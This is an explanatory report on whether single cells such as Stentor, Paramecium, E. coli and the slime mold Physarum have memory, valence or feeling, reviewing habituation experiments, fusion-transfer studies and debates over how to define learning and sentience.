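# Memory, Valence and the Question of Feeling in Slime Molds, Bacteria and Single Cells

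## What is being asked, and of which organisms

Bacteria, amoebae, ciliates and slime molds live as single cells. They have no neurons, yet their behavior changes with experience. Some respond less to a harmless disturbance after several exposures, and nearly all move toward some conditions and away from others. Biologists have argued about how to describe this since the early twentieth century. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, a review of that history, most came to accept that a single cell can learn in the simplest ways, such as ceasing to respond to a repeated stimulus, but rejected the claim that it can learn to connect one stimulus with another. Recent experiments have reopened the debate, and some authors now go much further, claiming that cells have feelings.

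The debate tends to conflate three questions: whether a cell retains information about its past, whether it treats conditions as good or bad for it, and whether it feels anything. The answers can differ, as the examples of a thermostat, a bacterium and a burned hand show.

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm. It retains nothing, so yesterday's cold doesn't affect what it does today. It acts to change some temperatures and leaves others alone, but this serves the people who set the dial. Hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold.

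A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, as the biologist Ken Cheng points out in The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*. So it carries a short record of its past. It also swims toward food and away from many poisons, which affects its own survival. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the bacterium feels anything.

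A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand back by a spinal reflex, which usually starts before the pain does. The next day the person avoids the stove. This example involves retained information, avoidance and feeling, and other people know about the feeling because the person can tell them.

### The organisms

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mold. In its feeding stage, the plasmodium, it is a single cell with millions of nuclei. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, gives its maximum size as about 900 square centimeters and its top speed as 5 centimeters an hour. Fluid streams back and forth through its network of tubes, with a period of one to five minutes. Where the cell touches food, the local pulsing speeds up and the surface softens, so fluid flows in and the body follows. Light and certain salts stiffen the surface and hold the flow back. A piece cut from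 a plasmodium reorganizes within minutes into an independent individual.

*Stentor* and *Paramecium* are ciliates, single cells that move and feed with rows of beating hairs. *Stentor coeruleus* is large, bluish-green and shaped like a calla lily. It instantly curls into a ball when something disturbs it, so an experimenter can count the contractions. *Paramecium* swims freely and eats bacteria, which let the psychologist Beatrice Gelber use bacteria as a reward when she tried to train it in the 1950s.

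*Amoeba proteus* is a freshwater cell that crawls by pushing out lobes of its body and engulfs its prey with them. This report includes it and its relatives because researchers have tried to condition them with food and electric fields.

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, is far smaller than any of these and has no nucleus. According to *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015), each cell has upward of 10,000 chemical receptors, many of them in large clusters at the leading end. Their combined output acts on several flagella, the rotating filaments that drive the cell. Researchers usually reduce the resulting behavior to two states, a straight "run" and a reorienting "tumble", and then average over a population. Lyon warns that this hides a good deal, just as scoring people only as walking or standing would miss most of what they do.

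Unlike free-living organisms, human cells in culture are parts of a larger organism and do not forage. ScienceAlert's *Memory is not confined to our brains, scientists discover* describes how Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues exposed kidney cells and nerve cells from outside the brain to chemical signals in different time patterns. The team measured the response with luciferase, a marker of activity in genes associated with memory in neurons. The "behavior" in this study is gene activity, so it is only loosely comparable to the contraction of a *Stentor*.

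### Memory and the kinds of learning

In this report, memory means a lasting internal or external trace of past events that changes later behavior. *Physarum* leaves an external trace, a trail of slime, and Reid reports that it generally avoids ground where it meets the trail again. Lyon contrasts a broad definition of memory, which requires only that information be retained, however briefly, with a narrow one modeled on humans, which requires the information to be detached in time and place from the stimulus that produced it. A bacterium's record of conditions a moment earlier counts as memory under the broad definition but is doubtful under the narrow one. Much of the disagreement over whether cells "remember" is about which definition to use, and new data would not settle that part.

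In sensory adaptation, a response weakens because the sensor itself has become less sensitive to a steady or repeated signal. For example, an *E. coli* cell in a uniform sugar solution returns after a while to its usual rate of tumbling. This adjustment depends on what the cell has recently encountered, so it counts as memory in the broad sense, but researchers do not usually call it learning.

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated harmless stimulus that is not due to fatigue and recovers when the stimulus stops, as when a *Stentor* contracts less and less often under a series of light taps. The definition that Rankin and colleagues published in 2009, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, rules out sensory adaptation, sensory fatigue and motor fatigue. These can look much the same from outside, so an experimenter has to exclude them. *Learning in Plants* lists features that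 help, and the most useful is dishabituation, in which a strong new stimulus brings back the response to the old one. An exhausted cell could hardly respond again so soon. The list also includes generalisation to similar stimuli and faster habituation to weak stimuli than to strong ones, whereas fatigue should set in sooner with strong stimuli.

Sensitization is a general increase in responsiveness after strong or repeated stimulation. Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, mention that *Stentor* responded more strongly to milder stimuli after an intense one. They write that sensitization needs positive feedback or some other amplifying cascade, whereas habituation typically needs negative feedback that builds up with each stimulus.

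Associative learning is a change in the response to one event because it has been paired with another. Habituation and sensitization don't require such a link. In Pavlovian conditioning, the standard laboratory form of associative learning, an organism starts responding to a neutral stimulus that reliably predicts food or harm. A *Paramecium* that gathered at a bare wire because the wire used to carry bacteria would be an example. Sensitization is the usual rival explanation, because food or a shock may make a cell more responsive in general, so that it also responds more to the neutral stimulus without having connected the two.

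### Value and feeling

A system has functional valence if it approaches or maintains some conditions and avoids or ends others, whether or not it feels anything. An *E. coli* cell that swims toward sugar and away from acid has functional valence. Lyon adds that the value attaches to a cell's circumstances as a whole, measured against its current state, so a signal that is neutral or attractive at one time can become aversive at another.

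The thermostat also meets this definition of functional valence, though only just. Some authors require a further condition. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, calls shape-memory alloys and similar materials "valence-sensitive" because they respond differently to different stimuli in ways that resemble preference. The paper denies them cognition, however, because they do not maintain themselves and have no standard of better and worse of their own. That condition separates the bacterium from the thermostat, but whether it has anything to do with feeling is a separate question.

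Felt valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience for the one who has it, such as the unpleasantness of burning a hand. The philosopher Barlassina uses "valence" this way in *Valence*, and pain is one of his examples. A *Stentor* would have felt valence if the blow that makes it contract were unpleasant for it.

Sentience is the capacity for experience, and some authors restrict it to experience that feels good or bad. Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which *The value of consciousness* explains as what it subjectively feels like to, for example, taste honey or have a leg crushed. A *Paramecium* would be sentient in the wider sense if bumping into an obstacle felt like something to it, pleasant or not. According to the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, a theory on which sentience began with the first cells, bumping into an obstacle does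 feel like something to a *Paramecium*.

Readers of this literature need to check what "sentience" means each time it appears. Dodig-Crnkovic attributes "minimal sentience" to bacteria because they move toward nutrients and away from toxins, but in the same paper lists them as having no subjective experience. Her formal definition of sentience nevertheless refers to meaningful experiences of preference, so the term shifts between a functional meaning and an experiential one even within one article.

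Proto-experience is the supposed simplest form or ingredient of experience, too basic for a person to recognize as a feeling. If it exists, it might accompany the change in an *E. coli* cell's receptors when sugar runs short, without amounting to hunger or displeasure. No experiment has detected it, and it is hard to say what to look for. Dodig-Crnkovic uses "proto-consciousness" for something different, which she attributes to fungi and describes as responsive but not experiential.

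The two kinds of valence matter most when someone argues from one to the other, and that step depends on what valence is. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, sets out three accounts, drawing on the philosopher Peter Carruthers. On a *hedonic* account, valence is the intrinsic goodness or badness of an experience, so unfelt valence is a contradiction in terms. On an *evaluative* account, valence is a graded representation of how good or bad something is for the organism, and it feeds into decisions and learning, in principle even without experience. On an *imperative* account, valence is a command, roughly "more of this" or "less of this", though Carruthers thinks this account leads back to the hedonic one. He prefers the evaluative account, partly because it is simpler. Mikhalevich replies that being simpler does not make an explanation more likely to be true, and she leaves the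 choice open.

These accounts concern creatures with minds, and it is debatable whether a bacterium represents anything. If it does, then on the evaluative account its swimming toward sugar could be evidence of genuine valence, but whether it feels anything would remain an open question. On the hedonic account, the swimming is evidence of valence only if it is already evidence of feeling, which is disputed.

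### Basal cognition

Much of the recent work on single cells belongs to a research program called basal cognition. Its founding statement, *Reframing cognition* (2021), argues that the cognitive sciences should study simple, early-branching organisms to understand later ones, as the other life sciences do. It treats cognition as a toolkit of capacities that researchers can study one at a time, among them perception, memory, valence, learning, decision making and communication.

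Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, contrast this with the older habit of defining cognition first and then asking which organisms fit the definition. They also collect the main objections. Some critics see no firm evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons resembles what psychologists study under that name. Others object that a mathematical model which fits both a bacterium and an animal doesn't show how the two are related. Still others define cognition by a special kind of mental representation, which makes the idea of a cognitive bacterium absurd from the start. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply that biologists never agreed on a definition of "development" either, yet the evolutionary study of development flourished. This is a fair reply to the demand for a definition, but it does less to answer the first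 objection, which only experiments on particular organisms can meet.

The program uses "cognition" to mean acquiring, integrating and using information about the world, which does not by itself imply experience. Cheng means this when he tells The Transmitter that "All life is cognitive". In Lyon's comparison of broad and narrow terms, awareness in the broad biological sense is an orienting response and the ability to attend selectively, and only the narrow human sense includes what it is like to be the creature. The companion paper *Valuing what happens* (2021) presents a framework for studying valence in any organism, but the words "and (potentially) affect" in its subtitle include feeling only as a possibility. Some members of the program do make claims about experience. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021), in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*,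 offer an account of consciousness that they intend to apply from the molecular scale upward. Their account is an additional thesis, and a reader can accept everything the program has found about bacterial memory without accepting it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Behavioral experiments can show that a cell learns. The experimenter records a response, trains one group of cells but not a control group, and looks for a difference that fatigue, damage or a change in the water cannot explain. The result concerns the cell's inputs and outputs. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* defines learning broadly as a persistent and adaptive change in behavior due to experience, but acknowledges that a purely behavioral definition also includes maturation and shifts in motivation, so researchers commonly add a hypothesis about the mechanism. Approach and avoidance are even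 weaker evidence. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses nonliving, self-propelled materials that in some circumstances follow gradients, steer around obstacles and coordinate in groups.

Molecular studies identify the receptor that detects a substance, the protein or chemical mark that holds the trace, and the step at which the response weakens. They can help to tell sensory adaptation from habituation by showing whether the change is in the sensor or further along. But a lasting chemical mark is only a candidate for memory until someone shows that it alters what the cell does later. In the human kidney cells, for example, the activity of memory-associated genes is good evidence that timing affects cells outside the brain, but it reveals little about what a kidney cell does differently afterwards.

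Neither method measures experience directly. The philosopher Viola made this point in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion* (2017), responding to the psychologist Eliza Bliss-Moreau, who had cited the movement of bacteria toward food and away from acid as a sign of rudimentary affect. Viola argued that shared behavior is evidence of at most a shared "survival circuit", the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's term for the mechanisms behind such responses. LeDoux traced these mechanisms back to early life without attributing feelings to bacteria. Viola also argued that scientists developed valence and arousal to describe felt experience in people, and checked them largely against what people reported. Bacteria can't report anything, so applying these descriptions to them means inferring a first-person state from third-person data.

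Viola applies his argument to all nonhuman animals, yet most people are confident that a dog with a burned paw is in pain. They have grounds beyond the dog's behavior, because dogs have nervous systems built much like ours and share a fairly recent ancestor with us, and we know from our own case that such a nervous system goes with pain. A bacterium shares some molecular machinery with a human neuron but has none of the nervous system's organization, so the same reasoning is much weaker when applied to bacteria. Anyone who thinks that cells feel, or is certain that they do not, therefore needs a further premise about what feeling requires.

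## Tapping experiments on the pond cell Stentor

Biologists have studied habituation more closely in *Stentor coeruleus* than in any other single-celled organism. The cell anchors its narrow end to the bottom of a pond and sweeps food into a mouth at its wide end. A knock makes it contract within a few milliseconds, but stretching out again takes about a minute, and a contracted cell cannot feed. If the knock came from a predator, contracting is worth the lost food. In turbulent water most knocks are harmless, so a cell that contracted at every one would spend much of its time unable to feed.

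Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, worked out what an ideal observer would do in this position. The observer receives noisy signals, keeps a running estimate x̂ of the disturbance's true strength, and responds with probability Φ((x̂ − ψ)/σ), which is the chance that the true strength exceeds a danger threshold ψ. Here σ is the remaining uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. With σ at 1, the observer responds about 31 percent of the time. Repeated mild taps leave the estimate roughly unchanged but shrink the uncertainty, and with σ at 0.25 the observer responds about 2 percent of the time. When the taps are stronger than the threshold, repetition makes responses more likely, which is sensitization. The model explains why habituation would be useful, but it is not evidence that a *Stentor* computes probabilities,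 since much simpler machinery can produce the same decline in responses.

### The hallmarks of habituation

Researchers who study animals recognize habituation by a list of ten features, most of them from a 1966 paper by Thompson and Spencer. The current version comes from *Habituation Revisited*, by Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, published online in 2008 and in print in 2009. Rankin and the other specialists met in August 2007 to review the older list. They changed the substance of only a few items and added one on long-term effects.

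Most of the evidence on *Stentor coeruleus* comes from experiments D. C. Wood published in 1969, *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Makushok and colleagues, 2023), and the much larger study *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026).

| Hallmark | Evidence in *Stentor coeruleus* |
|---|---|
| The response declines with repetition, down to a plateau | Yes, in all three sets of experiments |
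| The response recovers, at least partly, when the stimulus stops | Yes, over minutes to hours |
| Potentiation: faster habituation in a second series, after recovery | Yes, though some suspected incomplete recovery |
| More frequent stimuli bring faster or deeper habituation, and faster recovery | Partly; it depends on whether one counts taps or minutes |
| Weaker stimuli bring faster or deeper habituation | Yes, in Wood's work and that of Rajan and colleagues |
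| The decline is specific to the repeated stimulus | Partly; habituated cells still contract to harder taps and to light |
| Dishabituation: a different, usually strong stimulus restores the response | Neither recent study tested it |
| Dishabituation weakens when the second stimulus is repeated | Neither recent study tested it |
| Stimulation continued past the plateau still has effects, such as delayed recovery | Neither recent study tested it |
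| Some effects last hours, days or weeks | Hours, in the case of potentiation |

The gaps don't disqualify *Stentor*. In *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) treat only the first two features as necessary and warn against using the list as a checklist. They also note that several features contain an "and/or", so researchers can turn them into precise tests in more than one way. Without a dishabituation test, however, the case against fatigue in *Stentor* must rest on other findings.

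### Wood's experiments and the question of fatigue

Wood gave anchored cells a series of 60 taps at a fixed interval, let them rest, and then gave them another series. The share of cells that contracted fell during each series. This decline appears to be habituation rather than fatigue. Cells habituate faster to weak taps than to strong ones, the reverse of what fatigue would produce. A habituated cell can still contract in response to a harder tap or to light. Wood also found that how far a cell habituated depended on the number of taps rather than the number of contractions.

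A change in the sensor is harder to rule out. A tap normally opens channels in the cell's membrane and causes a voltage change, the receptor potential. This triggers an action potential, calcium flows in, and the cell contracts. In *Habituation in Stentor*, Wood (1988) compared membrane currents in habituated and untrained cells and traced habituation to a shrinking receptor potential. The action potential stayed almost the same. Rankin and colleagues exclude sensory adaptation from habituation, so one might object that Wood had found sensory adaptation instead.

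Rajan and colleagues cite a finding that answers part of this objection. Stimulating one region of the cell's surface habituates the whole cell, so the change is more than each channel's reaction to its own activity, and something in the cell must spread or coordinate it. Smart and colleagues distinguish habituation from adaptation by behavior instead of location. Adaptation concerns the level at which a response settles under a lasting input, whereas habituation concerns how responses to separate pulses decline and later recover. Neither implies the other. By that standard *Stentor* habituates, wherever in the cell the change takes place. The standard also suits a single cell, where a sense organ is hard to separate from the rest of the animal.

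### One step or a gradual decline

Wood's falling curves describe populations, and an average can mislead about individual cells. Imagine five cells that each contract at every tap up to some point and then never again. One stops after tap 2 and the others after taps 4, 6, 8 and 10. All five contract at tap 1, four at tap 3, three at tap 5, two at tap 7, one at tap 9 and none at tap 11. The share of cells contracting falls evenly from 100 percent to zero, so a reader might conclude that each cell passed through a stage of contracting 60 percent of the time, although none did. Five cells whose chance of contracting fell gradually could produce much the same graph, so only records of individual cells can distinguish the two cases.

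Rajan and colleagues filmed individual cells as they responded to repeated taps. They stuck a dish of cells to a steel ruler clamped at one end, and an electromagnet jerked the free end down once a minute. An adjustable stop set the force. The cells had sat undisturbed for eight hours beforehand. For each of 22 cells, the team looked for the tap where the contraction rates before and after differed most. Twenty cells showed a significant change at that point, and none showed a further change on either side of it. When the team shuffled the order of each cell's responses, the evidence for a step change in rate became much weaker.

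The team also ran the test on simulated cells whose responses declined gradually, and it sometimes detected a step in those too. They therefore looked at when the cells switched off. If a responsive cell has the same chance of switching off in every interval, many cells should switch off early and progressively fewer later, following a geometric distribution. The real switching times fitted this pattern well and the simulated gradual decline badly. The results were less clear for 44 more cells given gentler taps. Some hardly contracted from the start, and the timing was compatible with either explanation. Rajan and colleagues conclude that a single switch may describe individual cells better than a gradual decline.

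They model the cell as having two states, one in which it usually contracts at a tap and another in which it rarely does. In each interval, the cell has some chance of switching states. While taps came every minute, habituated cells almost never became responsive again, with a fitted rate on the order of 0.001 per minute. Yet after 15 minutes without taps, 90 percent of them were fully responsive, which implies a rate of about 0.15 per minute. No fixed chance of recovery fits both figures, so the chance must rise with the time since the last tap. The team compares this to a watchdog timer, an engineering device that resets with every incoming signal and acts only when the signals stop.

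Other results also suggest that two states are a simplification. Under much harder taps, all 20 cells tested still switched in one step, but the switches clustered between the fifth and tenth taps, as if several hidden changes had to happen first. Taps every 1.2 seconds habituated cells within two and a half minutes, far faster than taps once a minute, although it took more taps. To check whether cells were contracting in time with the expected tap, the team stopped a regular series and watched when the next tap was due. No cell contracted.

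### Faster relearning

A rested cell that habituates faster the second time may have kept a trace of the first round, even though its response has recovered. Wood reported this effect, called potentiation, in 1969. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a Harvard University study, was designed to measure it on a larger scale than earlier studies, which used a few dozen cells. An electrically driven piston tapped the dish from below. Each cell received 60 taps, a rest, and 60 more taps. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours, giving 12 conditions. With 100 cells in each condition, the team had 144,000 yes-or-no responses to score from video. They used only cells that stayed anchored throughout.

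They fitted a falling curve to each cell's responses over a series of taps, with four adjustable features: the chance of contracting at the start, the chance at the plateau, the number of taps needed to reach the halfway point, and the steepness. With taps one minute apart, the typical cell reached halfway after about 11 taps, but the range for 95 percent of cells was 3 to 27. The individual curves were much steeper than the average, which supports the finding of Rajan and colleagues. With taps two or three minutes apart, the individual curves were mostly more gradual, so the single step may be specific to fast tapping rather than general to *Stentor* habituation.

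The spacing of the taps had little effect on how many a cell needed. Cells reached the halfway point after about 11, 12 and 13 taps at intervals of one, two and three minutes, differences within the margin of error, so frequent taps worked faster in minutes. Recovery differed more. After an hour's rest, the initial response was back to about 70 percent of its original level in cells tapped every minute, 47 percent in those tapped every two minutes and 33 percent in those tapped every three. However, sixty taps at three-minute intervals take three hours, so the slower recovery could come from the longer training as well as the wider spacing. Even 70 percent after an hour seems low compared with the 15-minute recovery that Rajan and colleagues saw. They gave 30 taps instead of 60 and used a different device, but it is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain.

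After a first series of taps one minute apart and an hour's rest, the typical cell reached halfway in 36 percent fewer taps in the second series, though some cells took longer than before.

A skeptic can explain much of this without additional memory. The cells had not recovered fully, so they were already responding less when the second series began. A cell that starts lower will reach a given low level sooner, even if its responses decline no faster than before. The halfway measure allows for the lower start, but the later part of a decline curve can also have a different shape from the whole curve.

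To test whether a cell had merely failed to recover fully between two series of taps, the Harvard researchers plotted how fast its response was falling against how high it was at that moment, a graph known as a phase portrait. An invented cell might lose 3 percentage points per tap when its chance of contracting is 60 percent. If it has merely failed to recover fully, it should again lose 3 points per tap when it passes 60 percent in the second series. The second curve would then lie on top of the first, with only the upper end missing. If it loses 6 points instead, the rate of decline depends on more than the current response, so the cell must have retained something else.

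Formally, suppose a single memory variable x changes at a rate f(x, u), where u is the tapping, and produces a response y = g(x, u). If each level of response corresponds to just one value of x, then y and u determine x, and therefore how fast y will fall. The tapping was identical in the two series, so curves that differ require at least one more variable, which the researchers call a second-order memory. The curves differed in all 12 conditions. The difference shrank as the rest grew longer, which fits a slow trace that fades over hours. Across individual cells, the amount of recovery did not predict the amount of potentiation.

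The researchers acknowledge that if g is flat over some range, as in a strict on-off switch, cells with different amounts of stored memory can respond alike, and one variable might be enough. This exception may matter most for taps a minute apart, where individual cells behave almost like switches. The researchers also found that cells which habituated slowly at first tended to speed up most. They take this as a sign that the memory behind habituation gradually builds up the slower memory, as in a chain of leaky integrators, which are stores that fill with each tap and drain between taps. Measurement noise could produce part of this pattern, because a cell with an unusually high first score will tend to get a lower one next time.

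*eLife* published the study as a reviewed preprint, with two reviews and a provisional reply from the researchers, before any revision. One reviewer had long suspected that potentiation in *Stentor* was only incomplete recovery, and at first thought the new curves confirmed it. After studying the phase portraits, this reviewer changed their mind and called the result "very strong and important". They also asked about an odd portrait in one condition, with taps two minutes apart and an hour's rest. The researchers replied that the fitted curve for the second series had a slightly different shape in that condition, falling from the first tap. The portraits are drawn from these fitted curves, not directly from the yes-or-no data. The second reviewer accepted that memory in *Stentor* works on several timescales but wanted a clearer explanation of the potentiation analysis. The researchers promised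 to make their claims about how potentiation decays more tentative.

They also propose a more direct test, in which an experimenter would interrupt a series of taps, use some intervention to restore the response to its starting level, and then resume tapping. If the cells still habituated faster, this would show that a cell's response can recover while its memory remains.

### A sequence of responses in Stentor roeselii

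In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described a more elaborate change of behavior in *Stentor roeselii*, a species that usually stays attached. He directed carmine powder at the cell. Harvard Medical School's news release *Can a single-celled organism 'change its mind'?* (2019) summarizes what he saw. The cell bent away from the powder, typically several times. If the irritation continued, it reversed the beat of its cilia and drove the particles from its mouth. Next it contracted onto its holdfast, the mucus anchor at its base, and finally it let go and swam away.

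In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, failed to reproduce the sequence, and specialists largely stopped believing in it. But the two couldn't obtain *S. roeselii* and had used *S. coeruleus* instead, which swam away as soon as the carmine arrived.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the species Jennings had studied. Carmine rarely affected their cells, so they used pulses of tiny plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, which is poisonous. Their 57 filmed experiments show every response Jennings described, but few show his full sequence. One cell contracted once and detached, another only altered the beat of its cilia, and a third contracted 20 times after a single pulse.

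Statistically, the responses did follow a typical order. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered their cilia at some point. Where a cell both contracted and showed one of these milder responses, the milder one came first in 40 cases out of 44. Contractions outnumber the milder responses in the published records, so a cell that picked responses at random, with fixed odds, would be unlikely to start with the milder ones so often.

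But this need not involve memory, because the dose may have been growing. Dexter and colleagues could not tell whether the cells were reacting to the arrival of a pulse, to its length, or to azide accumulating over several pulses. They gave each new pulse when the cell seemed to have settled, rather than on a fixed schedule. They also had not set aside a control period for each cell. In the footage from before stimulation, cells showed an avoidance response in 10 of 70 cases, nearly always bending or a change in the cilia.

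The last stage of the sequence shows no sign of memory. After each contraction, a cell was about equally likely to detach or stay, however many times it had already contracted. Of 16 cells, about 8 would remain after one contraction, 4 after two and 2 after three. Dexter and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin, where earlier tosses don't affect the next one.

### The kind of memory involved

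The tapping experiments are stronger evidence for memory than the bead experiments, because the taps stay the same while the response changes. The change lasts for at least minutes after the taps stop, and if the phase portraits are right, a further trace lasts for hours. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) reviews evidence from several kinds of cell and concludes that single cells do learn, but by poorly understood mechanisms. In *Stentor*, no one has yet identified the channel that senses the tap, although Wood measured its electrical behavior in detail.

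The cell's memory may also be quite limited. Habituation does not require a living thing. Smart and colleagues describe a simple electronic circuit, with resistors, capacitors and a loop of diodes, whose output weakens under repeated voltage pulses and recovers when they stop. Experimenters have to pair taps to find out whether Stentor links one event with another.

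## Experiments on memory in slime molds

*Stentor* contracts within milliseconds, so experimenters can follow its habituation tap by tap, but slime molds react far more slowly. When *Physarum* meets a bitter chemical, it hesitates and then crawls across it in a thin strand, and the whole reaction can take most of a day. Researchers therefore train it over several days, and much of the disagreement about its memory concerns what builds up inside the cell during that time.

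### How a plasmodium moves

Actin and myosin, the proteins that contract human muscle, rhythmically squeeze and release the tubes of a plasmodium, making the fluid inside stream. Reid explains that neighboring patches of the cell are joined and synchronize with one another, so the contractions travel through the body as waves. These push the fluid at up to a millimeter per second, and the cell advances when slightly more fluid flows one way than the other.

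The flow also reshapes the tubes. Tubes along the main current carry more fluid and thicken, while those across it carry less and shrink, so the layout of the network depends partly on where the fluid has flowed. Useful signs of avoidance for an experimenter are a delay before the cell sets out, a narrow pseudopod (the extension it uses to advance) and a slow crossing.

### Crossing bitter bridges

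Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, used all of these signs. They placed each plasmodium at one end of a 13-millimeter agar bridge, with oat-flake food at the other end. The bridge was plain for 200 control plasmodia. For 140 others it contained 4 millimolar quinine, a dose that typically stops a plasmodium for several hours without making it turn back. For the remaining 70 it contained 1 millimolar caffeine, a concentration chosen after trials in which plasmodia crossed only below 2 millimolar.

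Every day for five days, the team moved each plasmodium, still on the food it had reached, to a clean dish with a new bridge. On day 6, some of the trained plasmodia got a sixth bridge with their usual repellent, while others got a bridge with the repellent they had never encountered. Half of the controls also got their first bitter bridge. All the plasmodia then got plain bridges for two days before a final test with the repellents on day 9.

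| | Control | Quinine | Caffeine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to enter the bridge, day 1 | About 1 hour | 2.5 hours | Almost 5 hours |
| Time to cross it, day 1 | About 1 hour | 4 hours | About 1 hour |
| Usual repellent, day 6 | Not applicable | Broad pseudopods, but still somewhat slow to cross | Broad pseudopods, but still late to enter |
| Unfamiliar repellent, day 6 | Strong avoidance | Strong avoidance | Strong avoidance |
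| Usual repellent, day 9 | Not applicable | Avoidance as on day 1 | Entered sooner than on day 1 |

During the five days of training, the quinine and caffeine groups both began crossing sooner and spread more widely, and the quinine group came to cross twice as fast. The controls barely changed, so practice at crossing bridges doesn't explain the improvement. Fatigue doesn't explain it either, since a tired cell should have become slower. The response to quinine recovered after two days, which also fits habituation. The response to caffeine recovered only partly, as the trained plasmodia still entered the bridge sooner than controls meeting caffeine for the first time.

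Boisseau and colleagues inferred from the day 6 test that the change lies at the sensors. If it lay at a central stage that handles all bitter substances, a plasmodium used to quinine should also have been less averse to caffeine, and it was not. They suggest that the cell might make fewer receptors for the familiar substance, or that the receptors might need a stronger signal.

They also argue that this specificity rules out sensory adaptation, which is harder to accept. It rules out a general dulling of the cell's chemical senses, but a change in only one kind of receptor would produce the same result, and they propose such a change themselves. The timing supports their argument better because it meets Smart and colleagues' pulse-based standard for habituation. The plasmodia met the repellent in separate episodes a day apart, and some of the effect of caffeine remained after two days without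 it.

In *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), an independent group in Tokyo, repeated the quinine experiment with a weaker dose, 0.5 millimolar. As in the original study, plasmodia covered a larger area of the bridge with each day of training. The rise in crossing speed was significant only after Yoneoka and Takamatsu divided the speeds by the average speed of control plasmodia tested on the same dates. This adjustment is reasonable because season and air flow affected every plasmodium in a batch, but the controls tended to slow down over the days, which accounts for part of the relative gain.

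Yoneoka and Takamatsu count seven of the ten hallmarks of habituation, including dishabituation, as met across the French studies. Later work on learning in *Physarum* includes *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, a study of the anesthetic propofol.

### Passing habituation on by fusion

Two plasmodia of the same strain can fuse when they touch. Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, used this to test whether a trained slime mold can pass its habituation to an untrained one. As Dussutour describes in Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, the team cut slime molds into more than 4,000 pieces, trained half of them with salt, and let pieces fuse in various combinations. A fused body that included one trained piece behaved as if all of it were habituated. When the researchers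 separated the pieces after three hours, both the trained and the untrained piece crossed the salt readily.

According to Space Daily's *The blob can learn and teach*, untrained slime molds ignored the salt only if they had been fused with a habituated one for three hours. By then, a vein had formed where the two joined.

Reid objects to the claim that an untrained slime mold acquired a behavior from a trained one. He argues that two plasmodia are a single cell once they have fused and their contents have mixed, so no separate untrained individual remains to acquire the behavior. In the fused bodies, the pseudopod that crossed the bridge was as likely to come from the formerly untrained side as from the trained side. Reid interprets this as one habituated cell extending from either side.

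The separation at the end of the experiment partly answers his objection, because the untrained piece remains habituated after becoming an individual again. But it also keeps some of its partner's fluid. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something in the cytoplasm, which it did not identify, carries the effect, but weaker evidence that one slime mold taught another.

### Salt as a circulating memory

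The simplest candidate for what stores the memory in salt habituation is the absorbed salt itself. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) kept plasmodia on salted food for six days and found that their sodium level was about ten times that of controls. Plasmodia with more sodium also showed less aversion to salt. The trained plasmodia got rid of most of the extra sodium during three days on ordinary food, which is also how long habituation to salt normally takes to fade.

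To compare aversion across different measures, the team used an index:

Aversion = | (average result on salt − average result on plain agar) ÷ standard deviation on plain agar |

Suppose untrained plasmodia take an average of 100 minutes to cross a plain agar bridge, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and an average of 180 minutes to cross a salty one. Their index is 4. If trained plasmodia have the same results on the plain bridge but take an average of only 110 minutes on the salty one, their index is 0.5. An index near zero means that the plasmodia treat the two bridges alike.

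Boussard and colleagues next tried to produce the effect without training. They placed a droplet of either salt water or distilled water on each untrained plasmodium and waited two hours for the cell to absorb it. In a salty arena, both groups were equally slow to put out a first pseudopod, but the plasmodia that had absorbed salt then spread faster. The salt therefore reproduced only one of the two parts of habituation. The droplet also touched the outside of the cell, where it could act on receptors, so the two hours of contact may also have served as a short training session.

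The team also tested whether the effects of training survive dormancy. A plasmodium that dries out turns into a sclerotium, a hard resting form, and loses about half of its protein and 65 percent of its RNA in the process. The team dried trained and untrained plasmodia, stored them for a month and revived them with water. Within a day, 94 of 100 trained samples crossed a salty bridge, compared with 54 of 98 untrained ones. Nearly all crossed a plain bridge.

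In that test the trained plasmodia had dried on salty paper, which could have added to their sodium, so the team dried another set on paper moistened with water alone. These lost a lot of salt to the paper but kept more than the controls, and after a month they were still bolder than the controls in a salty arena. Boussard and colleagues suggest that a little sodium may be enough to preserve the effect, or that sodium may not be the only thing that preserves it.

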